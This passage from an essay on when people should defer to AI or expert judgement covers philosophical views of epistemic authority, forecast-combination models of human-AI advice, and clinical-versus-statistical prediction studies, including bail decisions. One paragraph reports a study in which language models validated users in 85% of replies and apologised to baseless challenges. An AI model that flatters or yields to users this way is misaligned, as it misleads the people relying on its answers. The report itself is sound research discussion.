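where w is your confidence that the AI is the better judge of this question. A doctor who is 90% confident of that should move from 20% to 38%. She would move all the way to 40% only if she were certain. In ordinary dealings with experts w is close to 1, so the formula vindicates the total evidence view in principle while recommending something very close to replacement.

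Bokros reasons similarly about a doctor who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour. You may be 99% sure that your doctor is the better judge of your health, but you are far more than 99% sure that you shouldn't take that many pills. When the two beliefs conflict, you should give up the weaker one.

### Lange's case against replacement by an AI

Lange thinks the standard objections to replacement are stronger when the authority is an AI. Human experts and AIs can both miss a reason that a layperson has, but people who have seen an AI outperform doctors tend to assume that it has already accounted for their reasons, and its opacity makes this hard to check. Deference can also trap people with a bad authority. They may notice a human's contradictions or hesitation, but Lange argues that AI systems lack such markers of failure, and that algorithms may also choose what their users see next, which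 makes it harder for those users to recognise a corrupted source. Finally, replacement requires people to give up their own reasons, and a bare output gives them none in return, so a doctor who drops her reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis ends up with a belief she can't defend or build on.

This describes an image classifier better than it describes a language model, which will explain itself at length and express doubt if asked. But its expressions of doubt are a poor guide. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* analyzes 32,340 replies from 14 models whose answers were challenged with remarks such as "That's baseless", which contain no new evidence. The models validated the user in 85% of the replies and kept their original claim in 65%. A third of the replies included an apology, and in 59% of those the claim stayed the same. GPT-5.2 abandoned 0.8% of its claims, the lowest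 share, and a small DeepSeek model abandoned 40%, the highest. When users challenged health advice, 57% of the replies deferred to somebody else, often by recommending a doctor, which is little help to a user who is a doctor.

Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, is less troubled by opacity. A small child who keeps away from the stove because her parents told her to is just as safe as one who understands burns. Courts sometimes adopt another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning, because they lack the expertise to judge it. Ferreira thinks we should judge such guidance by its results, since no other measure is available. This fairly answers the complaint about missing reasons, because most patients follow their doctors on the same terms. But the child who knows only the rule can't tell that an iron is just as dangerous. Results on past cases likewise don't show whether guidance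 will be reliable in new kinds of cases, which Lange's exceptions are meant to address.

His own proposal is to defer by default but to withhold or revisit that deference on any of four grounds. He expects few current systems to earn the default. Medical imaging tools with a narrow task and rigorous clinical validation come close to earning it.

The four grounds differ in how much you need to know about the source of the AI's advantage.

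You need only outcomes to detect an AI's bias or recurring errors. If a hospital's AI keeps overestimating the risk for patients over 80, the hospital can see this in its records without knowing the cause.

When a comparable authority disagrees with an AI, their track records are all you need to justify suspending deference, but settling the disagreement often requires knowing what information each had. If one AI has this morning's blood test and the other doesn't, the conflict may disappear once both have it.

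**The question lies outside the validated domain.** Sometimes you can tell this from the list of tasks the AI was tested on. It is harder to tell when the question looks the same but the AI has lost its advantage. Suppose an AI predicted readmissions well at a hospital where it received laboratory results within minutes, and a second hospital sends them a day late. If the AI did better because its results were fresh, its record at the first hospital doesn't apply at the second. If it did better because it knew how drugs interact, the record should mostly still apply. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* makes the related point that a person's authority has a finer scope than her expertise, so recognising her as an expert doesn't tell you which of her judgements carry authority.

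**Evidence the AI probably didn't consider** can be a reason to revisit its verdict, but you can identify such evidence only if you have some idea of what information the AI had. The news about the patient's daughter is a reason to revisit the 40% if the AI saw only the chart, but not if it also read the social worker's note.

### Whether the exceptions make a practical difference

Lange presents his proposal as a total evidence view, but it is hard to distinguish from Grundmann's version of replacement. Both let you use evidence the expert lacks, and both apply only within the expert's field. Grundmann also lets you consult other experts. Under Lange's rule, you defer if none of his four grounds for not deferring applies. None applies to the doctor who has read the same chart and still thinks 20%. Lackey would give her reading some weight, but she would end up at 40% under either Lange's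 rule or Grundmann's.

The choice of view matters more for confidence, as with the operation, and for what people do before they hear the verdict. Lange hopes that doctors who have to watch for exceptions will keep their skills. That is plausible only if they keep making their own estimates, since a doctor who reads the AI's answer first may never find out that she would have disagreed. But someone who thinks the AI's verdict should replace her own reasons can also write down an estimate first, as practice and as a check, and then adopt the AI's. Under either view, the larger danger is probably that people use the exceptions too freely, since a doctor who overrules the AI whenever she can think of an exception is again choosing her disagreements nearly at random.

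### Whether an AI can be an authority

Lange takes the idea of an artificial authority from Rico Hauswald (2025), who gives a functional account of it based on how people relate to some AI systems. As with human authorities, the system is in a much better position than they are, they can't follow how it reaches its answers, and they defer to it. Hauswald would revise the usual view, on which an authority knows or understands far more about a subject than a novice does. Language models would fail that test if, as critics say, they neither know nor understand anything.

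Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue against treating the AI itself as an expert, because expertise in their sense requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems don't have. But they hold that a person who has made an AI system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. IBME's *New Publication*, a notice from a bioethics institute at the University of Zurich, adds that AI alone can have at most a weak authority in certain contexts. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar case about language models, whose answers often look just like human judgements but aren't produced by judging. The worry is that people will find it too easy to skip evaluating the question themselves, when the system hasn't evaluated it either.

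Some of Lackey's examples favour Hauswald. A very modest doctor may doubt her own diagnoses too much to believe them, and a creationist may teach evolution accurately without believing it. Both are reliable sources of claims they don't themselves know to be true. But an authority of this kind may not be an expert. Grundmann wouldn't call someone an expert if her reliability came entirely from trusting books, which is roughly how critics see language models. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) defends the comparison between AI and experts as a claim about authority and trust, not as a claim that AI is an expert. It also suggests that one thing can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

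Whether an AI understands its subject doesn't affect the 90/70 calculation, since 27 out of 34 would be the right figure for a thermometer too. Understanding matters for cases unlike the past ones. A pharmacologist who knows why two drugs together harm the kidneys can infer something about a third drug. If an AI has only learned that the two names often appear near the words "kidney failure", its good record with old drugs is little evidence of how it will do with a new one. Its critics and defenders should therefore expect different results on new drugs, and a hospital can test the AI on them without first agreeing on what understanding is.

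### Choosing between AI experts as a novice

Replacement and weighing both assume that you have already found someone worth deferring to. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree with them, what people who assess experts think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. A doctor whose two AI systems disagree about a drug could try all five, but if the systems learned from much the same text, some of this evidence loses most of its value.

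Novices have always had difficulty judging arguments because they often can't check the premises. Goldman thought they could still learn something from how well an expert answers objections. This is weak evidence with language models, which can respond fluently to almost any objection, even a correct one. Lackey's advice to look for advisers who explain clearly and listen well has the same weakness, since a model that validates its users 85% of the time will seem like a good listener whether or not it is right.

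Agreement among experts loses the most value as evidence. Goldman pointed out that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's word if they would repeat whatever he said. Similarly, if five models learned the same mistake from the same textbook, their errors are correlated, so their agreement adds little. Disagreement between them is still informative, because if two models contradict each other, the doctor knows that at least one is wrong.

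Outside assessment is still useful if the assessors can check the truth independently, as a clinical trial does. A grade from a third model with the same training mostly doesn't meet that condition, and passing a medical exam is weaker evidence if the model may have seen the questions. Evidence about interests is also still partly useful. A doctor comparing two AI systems can ask who built each one and whether the builder sells the drug that system recommends, but this won't expose a bias that both systems picked up from the same published trials.

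Track records are the most reliable test, because a novice can often recognise a correct answer that she couldn't have worked out. In Grundmann's example, only an astronomer can predict a comet's return, but anyone can see it when it comes. The doctor can likewise see which patients come back to the hospital. She should compare the two systems on patients discharged after both had finished training, since a model may have memorised the outcomes of older cases from its training data.

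## Models of what an AI adds to what you already know

The doctor can use track records to choose which AI system to consult, but how far she should move from her own estimate towards the AI's also depends on whether she and the AI tend to make the same errors. In the 1960s, economists worked out the basic mathematics for combining two forecasts, and several recent papers extend it to people with AI advisers.

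### The best weighted average

Suppose the doctor wants to know a patient's weight. Each weighing misses the true figure by a random amount, typically about 2 pounds, so the squared error averages 4. That average is the variance of the error. The doctor has weighed the patient once. The AI reports the average of four weighings, which brings its variance down to 1. Write H for the doctor's error and A for the AI's. If neither estimate runs too high or too low on average, the best weight to put on the AI's is

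weight on the AI = (var H − cov) / (var H + var A − 2 cov),

where cov is the covariance of H and A, a measure of how far the two errors rise and fall together. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, credit the underlying result to Bates and Granger (1969). The formula gives the best weight of advice for someone who can only average.

If the AI's four weighings don't include the doctor's, the errors are unrelated and the covariance is 0. The weight on the AI's answer is 4/5, or 0.8, because there are five equally good weighings and hers is one of them. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.8, so she improves on the AI's answer by giving her own a weight of one fifth.

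If the AI's four weighings include the doctor's, the covariance is 1 and the weight is 3/3, or 1. The doctor and the AI are as accurate as before, but she should now defer completely, because her weighing is already in the AI's average and mixing it in again would count it twice.

The best weight on the AI's answer can exceed 1. With a covariance of 1.5 it is 1.25, so if the doctor says 144 pounds and the AI says 140, her best estimate is 139. Her error is then so closely tied to the AI's that when her answer is higher than the AI's, both are probably too high. Claeskens and colleagues show that the weight stays between 0 and 1 only while the correlation of the errors is below the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, which is 0.5 here.

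In practice, the doctor has to estimate the variances and the covariance from past cases. Forecasters have found that weights estimated this way often do worse than a plain average, which is the puzzle in the title. Claeskens and colleagues attribute this to error in the estimated weight. If that error is unrelated to the forecasts, it adds var(weight) × var(difference between the forecasts) to the variance of the result. In the example with unrelated errors, the variance of the difference is 5. If the doctor's weight is typically off by 0.2, she adds 0.2 to the lowest possible variance of 0.8 and does no better than if she had copied the AI. If it is typically off by 0.3, she does no better than a plain average. Someone who has seen only a few outcomes may therefore do best to adopt a clearly superior AI's answer, even when the ideal weight on that answer is below 1.

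### Marginal value and overlap

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, start from what they call the marginal value of the AI's information. It is the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain from the AI's signal on top of what the person already knows:

marginal value = value of both signals together − value of the person's signal alone.

What an AI adds to what you already know can be much larger or smaller than its value by itself. In one medical example, one patient in 1,000 has a disease. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, and they rely on separate evidence. The probability of disease is only 6.5% when one of them flags a patient, but 83.1% when both do. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, neither flag is useful alone, but the two together can justify treatment. At the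 other extreme, an AI that summarises an X-ray the doctor has already read well adds almost nothing to her judgement, even if it would help a novice a great deal.

To study the cases in between, Amin and colleagues imagine a large stock of small cues, all equally informative. The person has some of them and the AI has some, and each reports an average. Information overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has:

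overlap = cues that both have / all the AI's cues.

In the weighing example, the overlap was 0 in the first version. In the second it was only 25%, even though the AI had everything the doctor had, so low overlap is not in itself a reason to keep your own view.

Cues in this model include what the AI learned in training. If an AI and a doctor read the same chart and only the AI recognises that two drugs are harmful together, the AI has a cue that the doctor lacks. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap in a given field stays roughly constant as AI improves, as long as newer systems draw more cues at random from the same pool. The overlap would change if the AI gained a new kind of source, such as a camera at the bedside, or if doctors changed what they looked at.

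### Counting the same evidence twice

Real people can lose by hearing advice, although an ideal reasoner can't expect to, because she can always ignore it. Amin and colleagues prove that, for squared error and similar measures, the benefit a person gets from an AI equals its marginal value minus a penalty for misusing it. The misuse they examine is correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's answer as independent evidence when it partly rests on facts the person has already considered. They cite experiments in which people made this mistake, including one with radiologists. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) likewise report in *The problem of dependency* that lay reasoners fail to notice the redundancy when sources share evidence.

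Suppose the doctor is estimating how well a patient's kidneys work, and she has six equally useful facts. The average for similar patients is worth another six. An AI has three facts, two of which she already knows, so the overlap is two-thirds. If she treats all three as new, she gives the AI's answer a weight of 20% when the best weight is about 10%, and she gives too little weight to the average for similar patients. Her expected squared error is then 1.3% higher than if she had ignored the AI. Using the AI's answer optimally would have lowered the error by 3.4%, and learning the one new fact directly would have lowered it by 7.7%.

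Amin and colleagues find that the effect of improving the AI depends on the overlap. The table shows who makes the best estimates when the person neglects correlation. The upper boundary varies with the problem, and is 75% if the person's own evidence is worth as much as the average for similar cases.

| Overlap | Best arrangement as the AI improves |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Person with AI, then AI alone |
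| 50% to 75% | Person alone, then person with AI, then AI alone |
| Above 75% | Person alone, then AI alone |

When the overlap is in the middle range, a weak AI makes people's answers worse because it mostly repeats what they know. At an overlap of two-thirds, the doctor with six facts does worse if she consults an AI that has fewer than four. With an AI that has five or six, she does better than either of them would alone. If the AI has seven or more, she should adopt its answer outright.

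The harm is modest, though. In this example, weak advice raises her squared error by at most about 2%, and by at most 12.5% even with complete overlap. A doctor who trusts a bad AI too much for other reasons could do far more harm.

The model also gives some support to Constantin and Grundmann's argument about counting the chart twice, since it shows when that mistake does more harm than the doctor's extra information does good. The eventual move to AI alone, which Amin and colleagues call inevitable, is inevitable only if people never learn to allow for the overlap, because someone who combined the two signals perfectly would never do worse than the AI.

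### When you don't know how good the AI is

The doctor in that model knows how accurate the AI is and misjudges only the overlap. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers someone who reasons perfectly but doesn't know how good the AI is. She can ask it as many questions as she likes and compare its answers with her own, but she can't easily check which answers are correct. A scientist, for instance, could collect an AI's predictions for a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but would have to run the experiments to find out how many were right.

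Byun and Wilder ask when she can find a rule for using the AI's answers that is sure to beat her own unaided estimates, whichever of the possibilities she hasn't ruled out turns out to be true. Let H and A now stand for the two estimates themselves, and T for the truth. For squared error, and with her estimates scaled so that they need no further correction, such a rule exists if and only if

γ < δ × var(H given T) / var(H).

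Here δ is the lowest covariance she considers possible between the AI's answers and the truth, and γ is the highest covariance she considers possible between her errors and the AI's. The fraction is the share of the variation in her estimates that is error, which equals the share of the variation in the truth that her estimates fail to explain. The errors she might share with the AI must therefore be small compared with the least the AI could know, and the more accurate her estimates are, the smaller those shared errors must be. If δ is 0.5, for example, γ has to be below 0.3 when her estimates explain 40% of the variation in the truth, and below 0.1 when they explain 80%.

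Rearranged, the condition holds exactly when δ is greater than the covariance between the AI's answers and her own. This means she has to be sure that the AI's answers follow the truth more closely than they follow hers. An AI trained on the writings of people like her could be excellent and still fail to meet the condition, because she can't rule out that it is mostly repeating what she already thinks.

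If her errors and the AI's are unrelated, or tend to go in opposite directions, she needs to believe only that the AI's answers have at least some minimum connection with the truth. If she knew exactly how good the AI was, she could benefit from any information in its answers that her own estimates didn't already contain. Uncertainty about its quality therefore gives her a legitimate reason to defer less, even to an AI that is better than she is. But this standard requires a guarantee that the advice will help, and people often take advice that will only probably help them.

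### Do people and language models make the same errors?

Byun and Wilder compared human and AI errors in two sets of predictions. In the first, people made 7,383 forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and GPT-5 answered the same questions. In the second, people and GPT-5-mini predicted effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the survey experiments.

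The ForecastBench figure deserves little weight. The average squared error was 0.514 for the human forecasts and 0.451 for GPT-5's, both worse than the 0.25 anybody could have scored by answering 50% every time. Experienced forecasters are rarely that bad, so the questions or the scoring may have been unusual.

The researchers also tried, mostly without success, to make the AI more useful by prompting it to look for what people had overlooked. When they gave GPT-5 a human forecaster's reasoning and told it to reason differently, the correlation rose slightly, to 0.985. When they told each model to abandon its own first line of reasoning, the correlations hardly changed, at 0.966 and 0.213. A much cruder instruction, to make an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, had more effect, lowering the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and −0.338 on the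 survey experiments. The latter was the only negative correlation among the 12 combinations of prompt and task that they counted.

The contrarian predictions for the survey experiments were the least accurate of all when used alone, with a squared error of 0.0351 against 0.0285 for ordinary ones. But they helped the most when combined with the human predictions, cutting the error by 6.5%, from 0.00524 to 0.00490, while the ordinary ones cut it by 2.7%. With only 43 experiments, the difference could be luck, but the theory predicts that a worse adviser can sometimes add more than a better one.

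Language models also seem to share errors with each other. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting questions to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. At a correlation of 0.77, three equally accurate models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Spiro concludes that someone who consults all three models learns only slightly more than someone who consults one.

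Error correlations like these can overstate how much information two forecasters share. In the earlier example of forecasting whether two coin tosses will both land heads, suppose one forecaster sees only the first toss and the other sees only the second. Each says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. They share no information, but their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because both forecasts are 50 points too low whenever both tosses land heads. Spiro measures error this way, as the forecast minus the outcome, and Byun and Wilder appear to do the same.

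The condition for a guaranteed gain instead concerns whether the forecasts rise and fall together among cases with the same outcome. In the coin example, they tend to move in opposite directions, because if the tosses didn't both land heads, at most one forecaster saw heads. So two advisers can be ideal partners even when their raw errors are clearly positively correlated.

Averaging also discards much of what these two forecasters know. If both say 50%, then both tosses landed heads and the right probability is 100%, but every weighted average of the two forecasts is 50%. In the rare disease example, likewise, two flags that each justify a probability of 6.5% together justify 83.1%. The formula for the best weight therefore gives only the best average, and sometimes a person should end up far outside the range between her estimate and the AI's.

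### Measuring what each party adds

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, estimate the marginal value from data, and not only on average. They use past cases that include the person's judgement, the AI's prediction and the outcome. They train one statistical model to predict the outcome from the person's judgement alone and another to predict it from both, then score the best decisions each model supports. The difference between the scores is what the AI adds. Starting with the AI's prediction and adding the person's judgement gives what the person adds.

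The researchers tested the method by having 421 people guess house prices. Participants saw six features of each house, but two, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, were disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with altered scales. One AI used all six features, with some noise added to limit its accuracy. The other used only the four undisguised features. The two AIs were almost equally accurate alone, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. But by the researchers' measure, the first could reduce the error that remained after the best use of people's own guesses by 4.6 percentage points, and the second by only 2.0.

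Each person priced 12 houses alone and then revised the guesses after seeing one of the AIs' predictions. Their error fell by 6.2 points with the first AI, which was the more complementary, and by 6.0 with the second. The theory predicts that the first would help more, but the difference was much smaller than the measure suggests was possible. Both reductions were larger than the measure gives for the second AI, because people's first guesses were well short of the best use of what they knew. When the screen also highlighted the features that gave the first AI its extra information, error fell by 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 with a standard explanation of the AI's prediction and 6.0 with no explanation.

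When Guo and colleagues applied the method to older data on detecting fake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available and people's own judgements about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements contained about 30%, so they would have done better to defer much more. The results for chest X-rays were more balanced, as the radiologists' reports and each of the five AI models contained useful information the other lacked. A hospital could use the method to choose between two AIs with equal records, but it would need enough past cases with known outcomes, and the opinions doctors gave in those cases before seeing the AI's.

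### Whether the models dissolve the question

In the example of the patient's weight, the formula gives the same answer whether the AI's advantage is information, procedure or knowledge. Earlier, the AI had three weighings that the doctor lacked. Suppose instead that she has the same four weighings as the AI but adds them up carelessly, and her slips add a variance of 3. Her total variance is again 4, the covariance is again 1, and she should again rely entirely on the AI's estimate. The figures would also be the same if she did the sum correctly but, unlike the AI, didn't know how to adjust for the time of day.

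In all of these models, the source of an AI's advantage matters only through how accurate the AI is, how much its information overlaps with what the person knows, and how uncertain she is about both. Rastogi and colleagues start with a taxonomy, but their mathematical model also reduces everything to weights. They simulate a person and a machine that see different features of a case. When the two share few features, it is best to mix their answers, and when they share most features, it is best to pick whichever answer is better for each case. The simulations don't take into account why the features differ.

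If the doctor had a long record of both her own errors and the AI's on cases like this one, she could calculate how far to defer without asking why the AI is better. This partly supports the view that a record of accuracy is all that matters. But the AI's record alone is not enough, because the two AIs in the weighing example had identical records, and she should have given one a weight of 0.8 and the other a weight of 1.

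Hardly anybody has such a joint record, so it helps to know where the AI's advantage comes from. If the doctor knows that the AI read her notes before it answered, she can infer, without seeing any outcomes, that its estimate already includes her evidence. If she knows that it had only the laboratory results, she can infer that what she noticed at the bedside is new information. The models explain why these facts matter by showing which number each one helps her guess.

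Knowing the source of the AI's advantage also helps the doctor predict what will happen when something changes. A calculator would let her catch up with the AI if her trouble was careless addition, but it wouldn't help if she had only one weighing. Pilditch and colleagues make a similar point about two doctors who agree on a diagnosis. They may agree because they saw the same test results, had the same training or talked to each other. The correlation between their diagnoses could be identical in all three cases, but a fresh set of test results would do little to correct a mistake that both doctors learned at medical school.

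A weight that works for one kind of question can work badly for another. Byun and Wilder fitted a formula for combining human and AI predictions on all the survey topics but one, then tested it on the topic they had left out. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, the squared error was about six times as large as with a formula fitted to that topic, but for experiments on how issues are framed, the choice of formula made almost no difference. They looked for a warning sign in how the human and AI predictions varied together, and found none that worked consistently. Knowing where the AI's advantage came from might have helped, but they didn't test that.

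These models leave out nearly everything a person can do with an adviser besides deciding how much weight to give the advice. Pilditch and colleagues argue that the usual Bayesian methods, which treat people much like measuring devices, fail once the sources also learn from each other. Doctors who read AI summaries and AI systems that train on doctors' notes learn from each other in this way. The doctor in the models also can't check anything, whereas a real doctor can add up the four weighings again, more slowly. If she gets the AI's figure, she no longer has to take it on trust.

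## Comparisons of experts with consistent statistical rules

A doctor who adds up four weighings carelessly would do better with a calculator. Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked whether expert judgement in general has the same weakness. They have experts judge past cases, apply simple statistical rules to the same cases, and score both against what happened.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* defines clinical prediction as a person thinking the facts over informally and perhaps discussing them with colleagues. Statistical prediction uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation, to turn the facts into an answer. Only about 20 comparisons of the two existed in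 1954, and they mostly favoured the statistical rules. By 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues could pool 136 studies in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%, and neither had a clear lead in roughly half.

These totals don't show why the rules did better. Many of the rules were derived from the outcomes of earlier cases, so they reflected knowledge the experts may never have had about which facts matter. Isolating the effect of a consistent procedure requires a rule based on no more knowledge than the expert has.

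### Models of the expert

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, built such rules from experts' own judgments. He used data in which 29 clinical psychologists had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The resulting model used the same scores as the psychologist, but it applied the same weights to every patient.

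Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation with the actual diagnoses, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The typical psychologist reached 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. The models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated in 86% of comparisons, and in 79% when Goldberg built them from a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest.

His mathematics shows what the model gains and loses:

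psychologist's accuracy = model's accuracy × fit + valid judgement that the model misses,

where the fit is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the model's. For the typical psychologist this comes to 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.046, or about 0.28. The model gains by removing the effects of boredom, tiredness and distraction, which help to keep the fit below 1. It loses whatever the psychologist got right by noticing patterns that a weighted sum can't express. The fit isn't a pure measure of consistency, though, since somebody who followed a complicated rule perfectly would also fit the model badly.

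Averaging has much the same effect as modelling. The average rating of all 29 psychologists reached 0.35, and a model of that average did no better, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the random error.

This is probably as close as any study comes to isolating the procedure advantage, which was small in Goldberg's data. A formula that adds three of the 11 scores and subtracts two others reached 0.44. Replacing the typical psychologist with her own model closes only 0.03 of the 0.16 gap between her and the formula. Most of the rest presumably comes from choosing and weighting the scores better, which is a knowledge advantage even though anybody could apply the formula by hand.

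Consistency made a larger difference in some other studies. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* compares experts, models of the experts and several cruder rules. The figures are again correlations with the outcome, and the last column shows results for weights fitted to some cases and tested on others.

| What people predicted | Experts | Models of the experts | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
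|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Dawes and a colleague built models with random weights, fixing only whether each fact should count for or against, and on average these did about as well as the models of the experts. This complicates Goldberg's explanation that a model extracts an expert's sound policy from her erratic behaviour, since the experts' own weights added little. Almost any consistent weighted sum will do, provided that somebody has picked the right facts and knows which way each one counts.

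Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He cites a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But the features they had coded did predict survival when a statistical formula combined them.

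Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and models of the officers were right about 72%. Goldberg then rescaled some lopsided financial ratios and rebuilt the models, after which 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on. When the margins are this small, technical choices can determine whether the officers or the models do better. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, correctly classified about 80% of the firms.

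### The broken leg

Meehl also described the best-known reason to override a rule, which is that you know a relevant fact the rule can't take into account. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema this week, but you learn that he has just broken his leg, you would be right to ignore the formula. The secret cloud seeding in Elga's example is the same kind of fact.

However, a broken leg is an unusually good reason to override a formula. Anybody can see it, the formula clearly leaves it out, and it almost determines the outcome. A doctor's impression that a patient "seems frail" is a weaker reason, because other doctors may not share it, the formula may already account for it through the patient's age and illnesses, and many frail patients do well at home.

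People can also object to a rule just because its mistakes are easy to see. In Dawes's only experience of a hospital using Goldberg's formula, the hospital dropped it because it made obvious errors. Any rule with a correlation of 0.44 will make obvious errors. The hospital needed to know whether its staff would correct more errors than they introduced, and the best evidence on that comes from courts.

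### Bail decisions

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied 758,027 decisions by New York City judges about whether defendants should await trial at home or in jail. Under state law, the judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charges and criminal record. They estimated that releasing people in order of predicted risk could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. The judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

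Estimates like these face the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new decision system come from the old one. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released. If the model would release him, researchers have to assume he resembles released defendants with similar records, but the judge may have jailed him because of something she saw in the courtroom.

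Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem of missing outcomes by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Cases were assigned more or less by chance, so both groups saw similar defendants. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and used the model to select more of them to jail until it was as strict as the strict judges. The simulation never released anyone a judge had jailed, so it did not require guessing what those defendants would have done. The model's choices still prevented more failures to appear in court than the strict judges' choices did.

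They then repeated Goldberg's comparison by training a second model to predict the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts. Unlike Goldberg's psychologists, the judges had private information, since they could see the defendant and hear the lawyers. The model of the judges still did better than the judges themselves. The researchers concluded that inconsistency harmed the judges' decisions more than private information improved them. A judge may notice something in the courtroom that bears on the risk, but she may also give too much weight to appearances, and overall what the judges saw seems to have added more noise than signal.

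A later analysis of the city's decisions suggests that the problem doesn't affect every judge. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan found that at least 32% of the judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility. Roughly, neither useful private information nor a different view of the relative harms could explain these judges' choices. The figure is a minimum, so it doesn't show that the other 68% judged well.

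Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who could override a risk score's recommendation. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, so that leniency alone didn't make a judge look worse. Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin.

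The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they had information it lacked. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar records. But when the researchers modeled the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, these judges did better than the model, and the less skilled judges did worse. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less skilled ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case where another defendant had committed a violent crime while awaiting trial.

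People evidently think they see exceptions to a statistical rule too often, but some of them spot real ones. A court would get worse results on average if it let judges override the rule freely than if it banned overrides, though a ban would lose what the skilled judges add. The court couldn't identify those judges by their experience, which was similar to that of the other judges, so it would have to track how each judge's overrides turned out.

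An algorithm can also be less accurate than a judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomized whether a judge saw a risk score's recommendation. Seeing it didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate. A ready-made score may be less accurate than a model trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases.

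### Testing for private information

Comparing experts with models of their judgments reveals the experts' private information only when it outweighs their inconsistency. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents ExpertTest, a test that can detect such information even when an expert is less accurate than a rule.

ExpertTest checks whether a doctor's decisions draw on anything outside the patient's record. Suppose two patients have identical recorded facts, the doctor admitted one and sent the other home, and only one turned out to need hospital care. If she had only the recorded facts to go on, she was as likely to admit the wrong patient as the right one, so swapping her two decisions should add errors about as often as it removes them. ExpertTest makes many such pairs, swaps the decisions at random a thousand times, and counts how often the shuffled decisions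 do as well as the real ones. If they almost never do, the doctor was using something outside the record.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Their comparison rule was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts about each patient, such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. About 42% of the patients had an outcome that justified admission, such as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or death within 30 days.

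| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients needing care who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
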